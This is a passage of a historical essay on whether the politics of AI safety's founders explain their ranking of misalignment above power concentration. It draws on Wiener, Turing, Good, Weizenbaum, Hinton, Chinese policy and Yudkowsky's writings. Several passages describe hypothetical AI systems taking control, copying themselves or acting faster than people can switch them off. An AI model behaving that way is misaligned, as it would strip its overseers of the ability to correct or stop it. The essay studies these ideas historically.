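*Forman Thesis and the Reception of Quantum Mechanics*, a conference abstract, reviews several other objections, which concern the kind of evidence used. John Hendry argued that historians have to look at physicists' technical work and private letters to see whether they had adapted to their surroundings. He also thought that only a handful of physicists rejected causality, mainly because of problems within physics. P. Kraft and P. Kroes objected that the link between quanta and the failure of causality became standard only after 1927, so Forman had wrongly read it into earlier years. Both points carry over to AI. An essay that Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote for fellow transhumanists may show how they presented a worry to friends rather than why they had it. A historian could also mistakenly read today's opposition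 between misalignment and power concentration into writings from 2000.

The same abstract separates a strong version of Forman's claim, that culture shaped the theory's content, from a weaker one, that culture affected how physicists received and interpreted equations they would have had anyway. It finds the objections to the strong version insurmountable. Similarly, politics may have produced the arguments for putting AI misalignment first, or it may have made some people readier to accept them. Evidence about timing can support the claim about acceptance without supporting the claim that politics produced the arguments.

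Historians have disagreed about which politics went with which view of causality. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011), in *The Forman Thesis*, say that Forman found leading quantum revolutionaries siding with conservative, anti-rationalist currents, while the defenders of causality often supported the Republic. Forman himself reports nearly the reverse. In his account, the physicists readiest to abandon causality tended to be progressive by the standards of German professors, while its defenders, with the notable exception of Einstein, tended to be conservative. An explanation that readers can remember with the sides swapped did not depend much on the physicists' party politics. The pressure Forman describes came from a loss of prestige that affected both camps.

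Forman admitted that he sympathized with the defenders of causality, yet he granted that the willingness to see causality fail in atoms had been extremely fruitful. The origin he described did not make the idea a bad one or protect it from later challenge. Carson and colleagues report that the work of David Bohm and John Bell made room for causal interpretations of quantum mechanics, and that Bell knew of Forman's critique, which may have encouraged him to look again. Even if it did, he still had to make his case in physics.

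### Predictions about what the field leaves out

A study from November 2026 comes closer to testing the AI safety field itself. Silva and Serena Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used language models to sort the papers into classes by title and abstract, and to record the harms, methods and communities mentioned in the likely safety and ethics papers. A second model from a different developer agreed on which papers to keep in 98% of cases, after weighting to match the whole collection. One of the researchers judged the disagreements by hand, and the original label matched that judgement in 73% of them.

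They drew three expectations from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. For each expectation they said what result would contradict it:

- Research on racial harm would stay out of the places where safety research appears. A rise in such research at mainstream conferences alongside safety would have contradicted this.
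- Safety research would rely on measurements of models. Frequent use of evidence from people, deployed systems and audits would have contradicted this.
- Researchers would describe racial harm as bias, and not as a safety problem. Abstracts that described it in safety terms would have contradicted this.

All three predictions held. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. But 55% of the 254 papers that focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all accepted papers. About 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, and about 1% drew on human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 3 of the 254 papers on race described the harm in safety terms.

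The count of 8 is the least informative of these results, because the researchers' definitions put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. They acknowledge the problem and rely on measures they consider independent of the classes, including this count. But the definitions decide which papers are among the 2,182, so the count cannot be fully independent. Where the papers were published and which words their abstracts use for racial harm are better evidence, and both support the same conclusion as the count.

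The study therefore makes a good case about what the field omits but does not show why. Silva and Oduro rely on Gebru and Torres's history for the cause. Rival explanations would predict much the same omissions. Safety researchers may have left racial harm to the ethics researchers who already studied it, and papers full of automated measurements suit the people who attend machine learning conferences. Those conferences published 76.5% of all the papers but only 11.8% of the papers on race, which suggests that they attract little work on race from anyone.

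The numbers also don't fit well with the idea that the field still follows its founders closely. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) covered scheming AI systems, methods of controlling them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training accounted for 72%. The study leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where the founders' concerns may be more prominent. It also does not measure attention to power concentration, since neither its safety topics nor its ethics topics include people using AI to seize power.

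Researchers could test the cause by combining this kind of classification with the co-authorship links that Roytburg and Miller mapped. They could identify safety authors with ties to the founders' circle and compare them with safety authors who have no such ties but have similar training and publish at the same conferences. If both groups ignore racial harm and power concentration equally often, the habits of machine learning would be a likelier cause than the founders' politics. If the founders' associates ignore these issues much more often, that would support the political explanation, though researchers would still need to check whether some associates joined the circle because they already had those priorities.

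## Did people with different politics reach the same worry?

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about machines escaping human control decades before the founders did. Some of the best-known people who share the worry today hold politics far from the founders' mix of libertarianism and transhumanism. Comparing them with the founders can help show what difference the founders' politics made.

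The strength of each case as evidence depends on whether the person's politics differed from the founders', whether they knew the founders' writing, and whether they only took misalignment seriously or also ranked it above power concentration. The last condition matters most, because the political explanation is about how the risks are ranked, and it is also the hardest to establish.

| Person | Politics | Contact with the founders | Danger put first |
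|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, mathematician (1951) | Thinly documented | None | Machines taking control; no comparison made |
| Norbert Wiener, mathematician (1954, 1960) | Critic of free-market faith, communism and McCarthyism | None | People using machines in 1954; no comparison in 1960 |
| I. J. Good, statistician (1959, 1965) | Little documented | None; he influenced them | Machines; no comparison made |
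| Joseph Weizenbaum, computer scientist (1976) | Critic of military and state uses of computing | None | Human power and the loss of judgement |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist (2019) | Campaigner against autonomous weapons | Yes | Misalignment |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist (2023) | Critic of concentrated wealth | Yes | Both, without a clear order |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist (2015, 2023) | Socialist | Yes | Abuse by governments in 2015; both since 2023 |

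### Turing's two radio talks

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast Turing's talk *Can digital computers think?* (1951), on whether a machine could rival a human mind. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes its warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do. Turing thought part of the danger was that we would feel greatly humbled as a species, even if we kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments.

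Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which people fear that machines will come to dominate them.

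Turing expected machines to take over, but he did not make an argument about misalignment. He didn't explain what the machines would want or why that would differ from what their makers intended, and he didn't discuss who might command them. His politics are also hard to pin down. As a Cambridge student in 1933, he joined an anti-war group that he described to his mother as rather communist, but that is weak evidence of his politics in 1951. His example shows little more than that someone outside the founders' circle could expect machines to take over.

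### Wiener's two warnings

Wiener is a much better case. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He warned about both dangers and once compared them.

In the 1954 revision of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, Wiener discusses a review of his earlier book *Cybernetics* by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle. Dubarle had imagined a governing machine that would collect information on markets and public opinion and calculate what was likely to happen next. The state would become the best-informed player in every human game and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned cooperation. Wiener replied that nobody need fear the machine itself, which was far too crude to take control of humanity. The danger was that such machines "may be used by a human being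 or a block of human beings" to control everyone else. Wiener therefore ranked the danger of power concentration above that of machine autonomy.

The same chapter also contains the other warning. Wiener compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants wishes literally, with ruinous results. He compared a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the bottle, because it is under no obligation to make the decisions we would have made or would accept. He then applied both comparisons to organisations such as corporations and armies, writing that they use people as cogs and will be just as dangerous as metal machines if people give them the wrong questions to answer.

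Norbert Wiener's politics clearly differed from the founders'. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage from *Cybernetics* (1948) in which he worried about handing his science to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima" and considered whether trade unions could help. Elsewhere in that book he attacked the American belief that free competition regulates itself, which comes close to directly denying the Extropians' "spontaneous order". He was not a communist either, and wrote that Russia had its Berias as America had its McCarthys.

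By 1960 his emphasis had changed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the popular assumption that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His argument runs in steps:

1. Machines act much faster than people, and machines that learn develop strategies their designers did not foresee.
2. People may therefore understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, and may not know in time that they should switch it off.
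3. So anyone who starts such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

His examples include a bottle factory set to maximise production, which bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with unsaleable bottles. Another is a machine that learns from war games how to fight a nuclear war. If the game's rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country is destroyed. He now thought that the dominance of machines Butler had foreseen was coming "nearer and nearer".

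Nothing suggests that Wiener's politics changed much between 1954 and 1960, but machines improved. In 1954 he thought it was too early for a chess machine that learned from experience. In 1960 he reported that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it, and he took this as proof that such machines escape their makers' complete control. This new evidence explains his change of emphasis better than politics does. But the 1960 article does not compare the danger of a machine with the wrong purpose to the danger of a tyrant, so it shows what he chose to discuss, not which danger he thought was greater.

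A reader on LessWrong, the founders' own website, was surprised by how strongly Wiener's paper overlaps with the site's discussions of AI risk (*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) oppose alignment and trace its basic assumption to Wiener's sentence about purposes. They call it the "AI-as-slave paradigm" and consider it unethical, and also unsafe because an agent that keeps improving will find ways around constraints that others impose on it. Wiener had largely made the safety point himself, writing that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

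A critic who blames libertarianism for the idea of alignment therefore has to explain why a man who distrusted free markets stated it first.

### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the other half of the founders' argument. In his 1959 report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he pointed out that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the process would then "explode". He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

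Good (1966), usually cited as 1965, stated the idea in the form that lasted. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, quotes that remark before criticising his analysis.

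Good's case is a less useful test of politics, because little is on record about his party sympathies and his hopes for technology resembled the founders'. According to an extract in Gizmodo from a book by the documentary maker James Barrat, the 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat also reports that by 1998 Good thought "extinction" should replace "survival" in that sentence, because international competition would keep anyone from stopping a machine takeover. Torres's account, in which people who long for superintelligence come to fear it, would fit Good quite well.

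Good influenced the founders. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with his 1965 proposal and defines the Singularity Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. So the founders' politics did not produce the idea. Their politics may have made a group of young transhumanists in the 1990s readier to take it up, when most computer scientists had left it alone for thirty years. Forman's critics were willing to grant him this weaker kind of influence, on how an idea is received, in the case of quantum mechanics.

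### A critic who feared people more

Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) is the best-known early statement of the opposite priority. Weizenbaum, whose Jewish family had fled Nazi Germany when he was a boy, taught computer science at MIT. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. It disturbed him that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients.

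He concluded that judgement depends on having lived a human life, so some work, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, should not be given to computers, however well they might come to do it. He also asked who would benefit from the research. He thought speech recognition would mainly help governments listen to telephone calls on a scale that human eavesdroppers could not manage, and he noticed that the American military was paying for it. In his view, computers had already helped existing institutions survive when the pressure of their own paperwork might have forced them to reform.

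Like Wiener, Weizenbaum feared that large programs had grown beyond anyone's understanding. Wiener inferred that such a machine might pursue the wrong purpose faster than people could stop it. Weizenbaum worried more that officials would go on obeying rules nobody could explain, and that nobody would be responsible for the results. He had no contact with the founders, who were small children or not yet born, and his politics were certainly different. His case best fits the political explanation of the ranking, because he was a critic of state and military power who thought the main danger of computers came from the people who own them.

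### What independent arrival shows

The sociologist Robert Merton studied cases in which several scientists make the same discovery without knowing of one another's work. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science records thousands of these cases, and that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 by 1922. He inferred that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and social needs, developments within the science, or both have turned enough investigators' attention to the problem. People had been rediscovering this hypothesis for generations, and they included both Marxists and anti-Marxists.

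Politics can enter through the second condition, attention. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes how Merton separated scientists' attention from the content of their discoveries. Seventeenth-century England badly needed a way to find longitude at sea, and this drew scientists to study the moon's motion. But Newton could not work out how the moon moved from that need, and urgency could not make up for inaccurate measurements. Politics may likewise have drawn the founders' attention to superintelligent machines without supplying their arguments.

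Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that several people make independently, even those that seem to have a single discoverer. For example, others later repeated many of the discoveries that the chemist Henry Cavendish never published. On this account, a genius does the work of many lesser scientists and so speeds up discovery, but is not indispensable. If this holds for AI risk, someone would have built a field around misalignment without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, perhaps later, but that field might not have had the same priorities.

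Recent work supports Merton's main claim but corrects him on how such cases are distributed. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, which they take to mean that the papers did the same job. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples. Merton's Poisson model would put most breakthroughs fairly close to an average number of independent discoverers, but Li and colleagues found a long tail, in which a few breakthroughs have very many. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often an idea will recur.

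But Turing, Wiener and Good can't be counted as three independent cases, because Good knew Turing, Wiener had visited Turing in 1947, and both Turing and Wiener cited Butler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computing pioneer who did not share the founders' politics would raise the worry with probability 0.1 if those politics were needed to find it convincing, and 0.4 if they were not. One such pioneer multiplies the odds that those politics were not needed by 4. Three independent pioneers would multiply the odds by 64, but three who had shared the idea with one another would multiply them by little more than 4.

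These cases also come from a search for people who worried, and most of the people who built early computers left no such warnings. A few cases therefore cannot show that politics made no difference to how likely a person was to worry. They can refute only the stronger claim that nobody without the founders' politics would have had the same worry, and one clear case, such as Wiener's, is enough to do that.

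Independent arrival at the same worry also doesn't show that the worry is correct. Inventors have independently designed many perpetual motion machines, none of which could work. Astronomers could check Newton's theory against the moon's motion, but nobody in 1960 had a superintelligent machine against which to check Wiener's fear. People with different politics independently did what the glossary in *Multiple Discovery* (2026) calls problem-finding, which means recognising an obstacle, as someone must do before anyone can try to remove it. Recognising a problem is a much smaller step than deciding that it matters more than other problems.

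### Three later converts

Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, all leading computer scientists, came to worry about AI risk after the founders had written about it, so they aren't evidence that people reached the worry independently. Their views can still show whether people with other politics found the arguments convincing, and why.

Russell's reasons are close to Wiener's, whom he quotes. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that engineers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, that people cannot write down everything they care about, and that a more capable machine will therefore do more damage when its objective leaves something out. His remedy is a machine that is uncertain what people want and so has a reason to ask, or to let them switch it off. He had plainly read the founders, since the third edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig discusses Yudkowsky's work,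 and *Human Compatible* draws on Bostrom. His public political work has mainly been campaigning against weapons that select their own targets. He devotes a chapter to misuse, including surveillance, but his main subject is control. Of the three, he is the closest to the founders' ranking.

In 2019, Bengio took part in a public exchange with Russell and others about whether a capable machine would resist being switched off, but the arguments for worrying did not persuade him until 2023, when, after ChatGPT's release, he concluded that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away instead of many decades or longer. He had already warned that concentrated wealth brings concentrated power, which endangers democracy. In his 2023 *Journal of Democracy* article, "AI and Catastrophic Risk", he argues that loss of control over AI and people using AI to seize power need to be addressed together,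 because measures against one can worsen the other.

Hinton is the most informative of the three because his politics are well documented and his priorities changed. He calls himself a socialist, and he left the United States for Canada in 1987 partly to avoid depending on military funding. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported a conversation between him and Bostrom, one of the founders. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and when Bostrom asked why he was pessimistic, he answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. At that time, he put power concentration first.

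Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. By then he thought digital systems might be better learners than brains, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it immediately. In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, he called surveillance by authoritarian governments an immediate danger and the loss of control to more intelligent machines a longer-term one. He added that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first, which is probably not how a libertarian would have reached the worry.

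His politics stayed the same while his forecast changed, and misalignment rose on his list. This is what we would expect if forecasts, rather than politics, explain priorities, and it matches Wiener's shift between 1954 and 1960. The case of Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, also supports this explanation. He has similar training and, as a vocal critic of Donald Trump, is no closer to the libertarian right than they are, yet he dismisses the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. He disagrees with them mainly about how present systems work and how hard better ones will be to control.

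### What Chinese documents put first

China's ruling party is not libertarian and favors state control, so Chinese priorities allow a comparison across a much wider political distance. A national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. Its list of risks includes AI systems that acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans, and the 2025 revision added preventing loss of control as a guiding principle. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for the most capable models that groups the dangers into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks.

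The government's framework lists loss of control among many risks, including biased algorithms, data leaks and false information. China's binding rules have a different emphasis, and the influence of politics on their priorities is easy to see. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The government's documents do not list the Party's use of AI to tighten its rule as a danger. An official committee could hardly publish that concern, so its absence is poor evidence of what Chinese researchers privately think.

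These documents are not independent of the founders either. A Chinese translation of *Superintelligence* appeared in 2015, and senior Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao have met Russell, Bengio and other Western researchers at a series of dialogues on AI safety since 2023. The comparison shows that the worry can persist in a very different political system, where other people decide how it ranks among their concerns.

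### Coalitions and polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation with long-standing ties to the founders' circle, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao signed. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

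Libertarian and transhumanist politics cannot explain that list of names, but the signatories did not have to rank the risks. The text's preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedom and civil liberties, national security and extinction. Someone who fears a dictator with a superintelligent machine could sign with as much conviction as someone who fears the machine itself. Signatures also depend on whom the organisers approached.

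The alliance between AI safety campaigners and the American left is ambiguous in the same way. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. Sanders is a democratic socialist who has built his career on opposing unaccountable billionaires. Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance and data centres bring people to protests, but that these are symptoms of a deeper problem, in which unaccountable investors and executives are concentrating enormous power in their companies. He thinks people worried about extinction are trying to address the same problem from another angle.

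Some people in AI safety do not welcome the merger. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would take on so many causes that the resulting legislation would leave out existential risk. His fear makes sense only if the new allies rank the dangers differently from people in AI safety.

Party seems to matter little to how much ordinary voters worry about AI overall. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, although women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance rank relatively high.

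The Seismic result doesn't prove that only an unusual political group would put misalignment first, because most of the people polled have not studied the arguments, and the political explanation concerns people who had the same information as the founders. Worry is also different from priority. A voter can reasonably worry more about a job that may disappear next year than about a catastrophe that may never happen, and still want somebody to work on preventing the catastrophe. Neither poll shows how Republicans and Democrats would rank misalignment and power concentration.

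### Belief and ranking

The cases show fairly clearly that people can believe machines might escape human control without holding libertarian or transhumanist politics. Wiener, who was on the left, reached this belief without the founders' influence. Hinton, also on the left, reached it after resisting one of them for years, and Chinese officials have written it into policy. Pointing out the founders' politics therefore cannot by itself explain the belief away.

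Of the early writers who had no contact with the founders, only two said much about the relative importance of the dangers. Wiener in 1954 and Weizenbaum in 1976 were both critics of concentrated power, and both put human power first, as we would expect if politics explained their ranking. But neither expected machines to improve explosively, Wiener because he thought the machines were too crude and Weizenbaum because he doubted that a computer could ever understand people as people do. Their forecasts would have led to the same ranking whatever their politics. Good did expect an explosion, and he went straight to the problem of keeping the machine under control, but too little is known of his politics to say whether they differed from the founders'.

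Separating the two explanations would require a person who had well-documented left-wing politics, expected very rapid improvement, had not read the founders, and compared the two dangers in writing. None of the people considered here meets all four conditions, and the third has become very hard to meet since *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014.

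## Did the founders' views follow their politics, and did their allies agree with them?

Yudkowsky has left an unusually full record of how he came to fear superintelligent machines. He posted his ideas online as a teenager in the 1990s, and in 2008 he wrote a series of essays about what he had got wrong. A historian can use these documents to date his change of mind and check whether his politics changed at the same time. Others in his circle also wrote about his conclusion, and several who shared his politics rejected it.

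### From faith in superintelligence to fear of it

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring Into the Singularity", about the arrival of minds smarter than ours. It offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" A few years later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, wrote that humanity's role was to "become or create our successors". He wasn't worried about what the successors would do to us. In his 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the argument he had used in 1997, which in plain words runs:

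1. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, no choice is better than any other, so people lose nothing by ignoring that possibility.
3. If it does, philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, so finding it will take a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence that found out what was right would do it.
5. Therefore, people should build a superintelligence as soon as they can.

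Yudkowsky later decided that the worst mistake was in step 4. He had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that reached a conclusion about what is right would be compelled to act on it.

Bostrom challenged the assumption on the Extropian mailing list in December 1998, arguing that some very intelligent people are wicked and that a machine might recognise what is good without wanting to do it. He therefore wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the designers might choose badly, and that a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" could keep people alive and screaming for trillions of years. He thought an AI should look for correct answers instead of defending answers its makers had picked, and that it was immoral to make sure the AI would be kind to humans.

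This exchange is better evidence than anything either man wrote later, because it records their argument as it happened. They belonged to the same movement and used the same mailing list, yet they disagreed about the belief on which the whole concern with misalignment depends, so their shared politics cannot explain the disagreement. Yudkowsky's side was, if anything, the more libertarian in tone. He described built-in values as "coercions", and he objected that a plan to synchronise everyone's enhancement would take the Amish along "kicking and screaming". "Coercion" may have been partly his technical term for goals imposed on a machine, so the word alone proves little. But if libertarian feeling influenced either of them here, it weighed against designing an AI's values.

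Yudkowsky's view shifted slowly after he helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he asked whether a mind beyond ours would be "benevolent or malevolent" and described a design meant to make it benevolent. But he had not yet given up his old view. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another of the 2008 essays, he recalls treating friendly design as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He still intended to start writing code as soon as the institute had enough money.

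*My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) describes the final step. Yudkowsky had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, and for a science fiction story he invented a third thing, a physical effect that forced a particular outcome. What the three had in common gave him the idea of an optimisation process, which he defines as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". The region need not be a good one. He looked back at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates the realisation to late 2002.

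By 2004, the fear that AI could wipe out humanity was central to Yudkowsky's work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he treats finding a design that avoids this as the hard part of the problem. One of his examples is an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the solar system with tiny copies of them.

| Date | What he expected of superintelligence | What he thought about technology and its control |
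|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | It would find out what is right and do it | Build it as fast as possible |
| 2001 | Probably the same, with friendly design as insurance | Build it soon; governments can't usefully control it |
| Late 2002 or 2003 | It would destroy us unless someone designed it correctly | Stop, because nobody knows how to build it safely |
| 2004 | The same | Its programmers should not decide humanity's future |
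| 2008 | The same | Regulation usually does harm, but private industry had disappointed him too |

### What stayed the same

Yudkowsky's distrust of regulation came from his childhood. His father used to say that today's government would have banned cars to protect saddle makers. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's answer to people who predicted famine and exhausted resources. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that these influences taught him to divide the world into scientists and engineers, who had raised everyone's standard of living, and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of wanting applause or planning to regulate it out of existence.

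Yudkowsky still held most of this view in 2008. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes 20,000 to 120,000. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he wrote that technophiles were "more or less correct" about the consequences of regulation, and that he still doubted governments could do anything sensible about friendly AI.

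Yudkowsky distrusted regulators both in 1997, when he expected a superintelligence to be moral, and in 2004, when he expected one to kill everybody. That distrust may have contributed to his change of view, but it cannot explain the change by itself, because it stayed the same. He attributes the change to something he came to understand about goals.

Yudkowsky's politics may still have influenced his response to the new idea by making some options seem natural. Someone who discovers a deadly technology and trusts governments might call for a law, while someone who distrusts them might try to solve the engineering problem first, as Yudkowsky did. His politics more plausibly explain what he did about the danger than why he believed in it.

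Yudkowsky's politics also explain his early confidence about superintelligence better than his later fear of it. He says that his childhood technophilia led him to treat any progress toward superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". By his account, the outlook that critics blame for his worry about misalignment kept him from worrying about it for years.

Torres's explanation fits the timing better than a simpler one would. Torres says that transhumanists first longed for AGI and then feared it, and Yudkowsky did so in that order. But in Torres's account some of them became afraid as AGI seemed to come closer, and nothing that happened in AI in 2002 made it look close. Yudkowsky's fear came from a new argument, and transhumanism explains why he had already spent six years thinking about superintelligence when he thought of it.

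*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is evidence against treating Yudkowsky's outlook as constant. He writes there that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" at the moment he realised what his old AI design would do. If technophilia counts as part of his politics, his politics and his view of AI changed together. By his account, the realisation came first and the loss of faith in technology followed. A critic who thinks he lost that faith first, for some political reason, would need a document from before the autumn of 2002 that shows this.

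### How far to trust a memoir

Most of this chronology relies on essays that Yudkowsky wrote between five and twelve years after the events. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he can't stand to read his old writing, that people who were present have already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure in what order the events happened, "let alone what year". Yudkowsky and Ruby's guide to the essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the final change to 2003 instead of late 2002.

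A bigger difficulty is that people are bad at identifying what caused their beliefs, even when they remember the dates. Yudkowsky has given several causes for his early mistake. In a mailing-list message of December 2004, apparently by him, the writer blames his parents and other "annoying" people for repeatedly saying that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He says that it does in humans, and that defending this point led him to the wrong conclusion about machines. In 2008 he blamed technophilia in one essay, but in another he wrote that no amount of technophilia could have misled him if he had held his own position to the standard he applied to other people's. These explanations may all be true, but the 2008 essays were meant to teach readers how to reason, and an author with that purpose will naturally attribute the mistake to bad reasoning and its correction to better reasoning.

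Documents from the time show that he changed his mind while remaining a transhumanist. The 1996 announcement shows his enthusiasm, the 1998 email shows him rejecting built-in values, and the papers of 2001 and 2004 show friendliness becoming his main concern. Readers have mostly his own word for why he changed his mind.

The political explanation therefore passes the easy part of the timing test, because Yudkowsky's politics came before his fear of AI. It fails the hard part, which requires his ranking to have changed soon after his politics did, with no new argument in between. On the invented figures used earlier for process tracing, these two results together would leave the odds of the political explanation almost unchanged. The evidence is stronger against the narrower claim that libertarian or transhumanist politics made him believe machines would be dangerous by default, because he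 held the opposite belief for years with the same politics.

There is less evidence about Bostrom. He had the worry by 1998, and no document shows him acquiring it. That same year he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give transhumanism a broader political base than the Extropians had. In a 2006 paper he argued that a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could turn out well or badly. A committed libertarian would hardly have been so even-handed about a world government. If his politics changed during the years when superintelligence became his main subject, they seem to have moved away from the politics critics blame.

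### Had the founders thought of power concentration?

A person can neglect a danger without ever having thought of it, or can think of it and decide to work on something else. In the second case, a critic can examine the person's reasons.

By 2002, the founders had thought of power concentration as people now describe it. Bostrom's list of existential risks from that year includes a repressive totalitarian global regime, and he explains how AI could produce one. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could choose its goals, and if the machine became powerful quickly enough, the whole future might reflect the peculiar values of its owners or designers. He also listed a world takeover by a single uploaded human mind that had enhanced itself until nobody could oppose it.

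Misalignment also ranked below other threats on that list. Bostrom arranged the threats that could end humanity suddenly in rough order of probability, though he warned readers not to take the order too seriously. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a simulation and someone switches it off third. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth. His politics had not led him to concentrate on misalignment by 2002, whatever led him to do so later.

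In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Two of his reasons concern power. He did not want the programmers to hijack humanity's future by writing in their own values, and he did not want to give anyone a motive to fight over who wrote the first instructions. When people asked what would happen if terrorists built an AI, he answered that he thought the result would be as bad as if well-meaning researchers with venture capital built one, because neither group would know how to make it do what they wanted. He also thought the researchers were much more likely to get there first. He added that people are tempted to respond to the question by arguing about politics, which feels more like progress than it is.

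This is the clearest statement of why a founder put power concentration second, and the reason is technical. It is a good reason as long as nobody can make an AI do what they want, but it weakens as developers get better at that. A founder who accepted this reason in 2004 should have planned to return to power concentration later.

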